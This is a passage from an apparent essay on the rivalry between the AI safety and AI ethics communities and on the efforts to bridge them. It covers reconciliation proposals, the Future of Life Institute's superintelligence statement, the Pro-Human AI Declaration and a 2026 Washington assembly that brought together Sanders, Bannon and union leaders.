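
McQue's 2026 guide lists more camps and divides the safety community in two. She describes "safetyists" as researchers and advocates who call for regulation, and effective altruists as people who generally fund such work. This distinction is useful, but her examples don't fit it. She puts Yudkowsky with the effective altruists, though he has spent his career on research and advocacy. The Standard's *Doomers and boosters*, a guide from the same month, leaves out the ethics community.

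| Guide | AI safety community | AI ethics community | Other camps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schneier and Sanders, 2023 | "Doomsayers" | "Reformers" | "Warriors" |
| NPR, September 2026 | "Safetyists"; effective altruists | "AI ethics" | Accelerationists and the tech right; the populist right; "AI as a normal technology" |
| The Standard, September 2026 | "Doomers" | Absent | Accelerationists; large companies that proceed with caution |

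The third guide gives ethics researchers only weak evidence that the argument about extinction pushes them out of view, because it is about whether to slow AI down, and a writer on that question might not think of biased hiring software. The NPR guide suggests that the ethics community's public image has changed less than the field around it. McQue still defines the community for a general audience partly by its disagreement with AI safety, introducing its members as people who want society to focus on harms AI is already causing "rather than on hypothetical existential risks".

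### What the peace proposals ask people to give up

Several researchers have tried to bring the two communities together. Their proposals differ mainly in how much they ask each side to concede.

In *Bridging the Gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas propose only that people stop requiring their allies to agree with their reasons. They borrow the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who noticed that judges can agree on a verdict without agreeing on a theory of law. An ethics researcher might want outsiders to test AI models because she expects them to find discrimination, while a safety researcher expects them to find deception. Both can support a law that gives the testers access. But their reasons matter again when the law needs details. If the testers have time for only one set of tests, for example, somebody has to choose between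 looking for discrimination and looking for deception.

Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone suggested in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020) that people drop the labels "near-term" and "long-term". They argued that these labels combine four separate questions: how advanced the AI system is, and how distant, how certain and how extreme its effects are. For example, facial recognition could help a dictatorship stay in power for a century. The technology already exists, but the worst of the harm would be distant and extreme, so neither label fits.

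The labels also imply insults. *Views on AI aren't binary*, by Thorin Bristow, Luke Thorburn and Diana Acosta-Navas, points out that "near-term" can make people who study discrimination sound short-sighted, although discrimination will be around for the foreseeable future. "Long-term" makes the other side sound far-sighted, although failures of control may do serious harm within a decade. These words are easy to give up in a research paper but harder to give up in a fundraising appeal, where a simple contrast helps donors understand what they are paying for.

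Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas want people to adopt new words, stop thinking in terms of two camps, and become "surprising validators", who say so publicly when they agree with the other side or disagree with their own. They report that some ethics researchers want safety researchers to acknowledge that talk of extinction benefits AI companies whether or not the danger is real. In return, critics of longtermism would have to accept that a person can want AI to be safe without sharing the beliefs that Gebru and Torres call TESCREAL. Bristow and colleagues adapt the philosopher John Rawls's distinction between the general concept of justice and particular conceptions of it. On their account, the TESCREAL version of AI safety is one conception, and people can reject it and develop a better one.

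These concessions are harder because people make them in front of their own side. Bristow and colleagues thanked everyone who commented on their draft but named nobody, "due to the sensitivity of the topic", and they withheld some references to protect individuals. Coser's theory predicts trouble for people who stand between two groups in conflict, and these precautions suggest that some people in that position expected it.

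The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, led by Stuart Russell, includes both communities' words in its name. It held its first conference in Paris in February 2025. The association requires little of its members, who can keep their beliefs and go on attending FAccT, so it may not change much. Papers that engage seriously with the other field are rare, and two people can speak at the same conference without reading each other's work. Russell also signed the pause letter, so a suspicious ethics researcher could see the association as a safety organisation despite its name. The association could best address that suspicion by showing who chooses its speakers and who funds it.

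### The case against merging

Some people object to any attempt to build bridges between the two communities. Bristow and colleagues mention critics who deny that there is value on "both sides". They believe these critics are a minority, but they withhold the references to them. The objection still deserves consideration because there is a good argument for it.

A merger could hide disagreements that still affect decisions. A researcher who thinks superintelligence could arrive in five years and one who thinks it is a sales pitch can both sign a sentence about "a range of AI risks", but they will still disagree about how to spend the next grant. The richer partner could also end up deciding for both, and Google's transfer of most of an ethics group to its Trust and Safety team is a warning of this.

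Bristow and colleagues reply that an institution can give different concerns to different teams, and that each side should offer terms the other could reasonably accept. Separate teams would help keep the disagreements visible. They would protect the weaker side only if each team controlled its own budget, because a manager who controls both budgets can still underfund one team.

The objection is stronger against joint institutions than against joint campaigns. People who campaign together for one law keep their own organisations and can leave when it passes. They still have to agree on a text, however, and the partners with less influence may find that it leaves out their main concern.

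### The superintelligence statement

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, published a *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably. The requirement for public buy-in resembles the ethics side's demand that company heads shouldn't decide for everyone else.

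The preamble first lists the danger of people becoming economically obsolete and losing power, then of their losing freedom, civil liberties, dignity and control, then risks to national security, and finally extinction. The 2023 extinction-risk statement named only extinction as a harm from AI. This time the organisers gave people who cared about jobs or civil liberties their own reasons to sign.

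The statement was close to the kind of agreement Stix and Maas had recommended, because its signers, who included Bannon, didn't even agree on what they were asking for. Russell wrote that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures, according to The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction*. Another signer, writing in Asia Times, called it an unequivocal demand for a global ban. A third wrote in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (2025) that superintelligence would probably kill everyone.

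Signatories from the safety community are much easier to identify than any from the ethics community. Hinton, Bengio and Russell all signed. The institute's summary, which appears beside Hardin (2026), in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, also names Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, the former Irish president Mary Robinson and the actor Stephen Fry. It names no prominent researcher on fairness or accountability. Some may have signed without being named in the summary, and others may have refused or never been asked.

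Few people explain in public why they didn't sign something, so the best guide to a refusal is what the critics said in 2023. The "Stochastic Parrots" authors had objected to both the pause letter's content and the institute behind it. The 2025 statement had the same organiser and concerned even more powerful AI. Someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy might also see a ban on it as advertising for the companies that promise to build it. We therefore can't tell from a missing signature which objection mattered more.

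### A declaration with a wider agenda

The institute's next project makes a better comparison because it had the same organiser but different content. In January 2026 about 90 political, religious and labour leaders met at a hotel in New Orleans. Attack of the Fanboy's *Progressive activists and MAGA figures met in secret over AI fears*, which summarises a report by The Verge, says they didn't know who else was coming until they arrived. The organisers deliberately left out the AI industry, whose executives had attended the institute's 2017 conference at Asilomar.

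The result was *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which contains 33 principles. It repeats the demand for a ban on superintelligence and adds clauses against AI monopolies and companies' undue influence over the rules that govern them, and for people's rights over their data. Companies would be liable for defects and would have to describe their systems' abilities honestly, and executives could face criminal penalties. An ethics researcher could have written most of these clauses, except the one on superintelligence.

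Meredith Whittaker signed it, as did Bengio and Russell. In 2023 she had called talk of extinction a "ghost story", but she now signed alongside people who took that risk seriously. The text carried the name of an institute whose pause letter other ethics researchers had attacked, and Bannon was also a signer. Evidently she was willing to accept these associations once the text addressed corporate power. This is only one person's decision, and she may have changed her mind about other things in those three years.

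The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, had signed the critical letter before the Bletchley summit. Its Tech Institute now supported the declaration, but only in "spirit", and attached its own statement. The institute wrote that work is essential to human dignity, that nobody should concede that AI adoption is inevitable, and that people must recognise the technology's limits. These reservations were about the declaration's content, and the last two are close to what Bender has argued for years.

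The declaration also shows what a group can lose by joining a broad coalition. None of its 33 principles mentions racial or sexual discrimination, the subject AI ethics became known for. Discrimination appears only in the statement that the AFL-CIO Tech Institute added. The organisers may have overlooked the subject, but a group that had to satisfy both progressive activists and Bannon would have found it hard to agree on a clause about race. This omission is the strongest evidence for the worry about absorption, although nothing in the declaration stops a signer from campaigning against discrimination elsewhere.

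The safety side changed its language too. The preamble attacks "an influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity, and one conservative supporter accused Silicon Valley of "a transhumanist project". Gebru and Torres had made much the same complaint about the movements they associated with AI safety. In 2026 an institute that ethics researchers had called longtermist was publishing this criticism of the companies. It may have chosen the words to appeal to religious conservatives, and they don't show what its staff believe about the far future. But it now publicly called itself "pro-human", a name that belongs to neither community. Its co-founder Anthony Aguirre also helped found a separate Pro-Human AI Coalition, whose more than 50 organisations say they want AI to be "safe, democratized, and fair".

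### The Pro-Human Assembly

On 15 September 2026 the Future of Life Institute brought many of these people together in Washington for a Pro-Human Assembly. According to Curi's *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI* (2026), Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic a week earlier, was due to appear with Bernie Sanders and Bannon. The announced speakers included the heads of the AFL-CIO and the American Federation of Teachers and a leader of the actors' union, according to The National's *Bernie Sanders and former Trump adviser to join AI event in Washington* (2026). The Archbishop of San Francisco was also due to attend.

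Judging by press accounts, the ethics community's concerns were better represented that day than its researchers. The accounts mention politicians, industry researchers and leaders of campaign groups, but no well-known fairness researcher, and they don't report that anyone refused to come. The unions raised the ethics community's concern with labour, but they were representing their own members and didn't need researchers to speak for them.

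The clearest split at the assembly was over China. Sanders wanted Trump to agree with President Xi Jinping to slow AI down. Bannon wanted to cut China off from American AI and stop training Chinese students in technology, which produced "a rather awkward silence", according to The New Republic's *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common*. They also differed over domestic policy, where Sanders proposed a moratorium on new data centres and a public fund to share out the AI companies' wealth. Simmel expected such alliances to weaken once the enemy had gone, but the members of this one disagreed about important matters while their enemies were still in the White House and running the largest companies.

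It may still have had some political effect. Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the next day, according to Stan's *Hit the brakes* (2026). Sanders and the Democratic congressman Greg Casar then introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and to pause advanced AI development until there are federal safety rules. In Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, Casar warns that superintelligence could kill countless people if "the wrong humans" controlled it or if it went rogue. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan had complained in 2023 that the extinction-risk statement overlooked the danger of rogue humans. Casar's warning includes both rogue humans and rogue AI.
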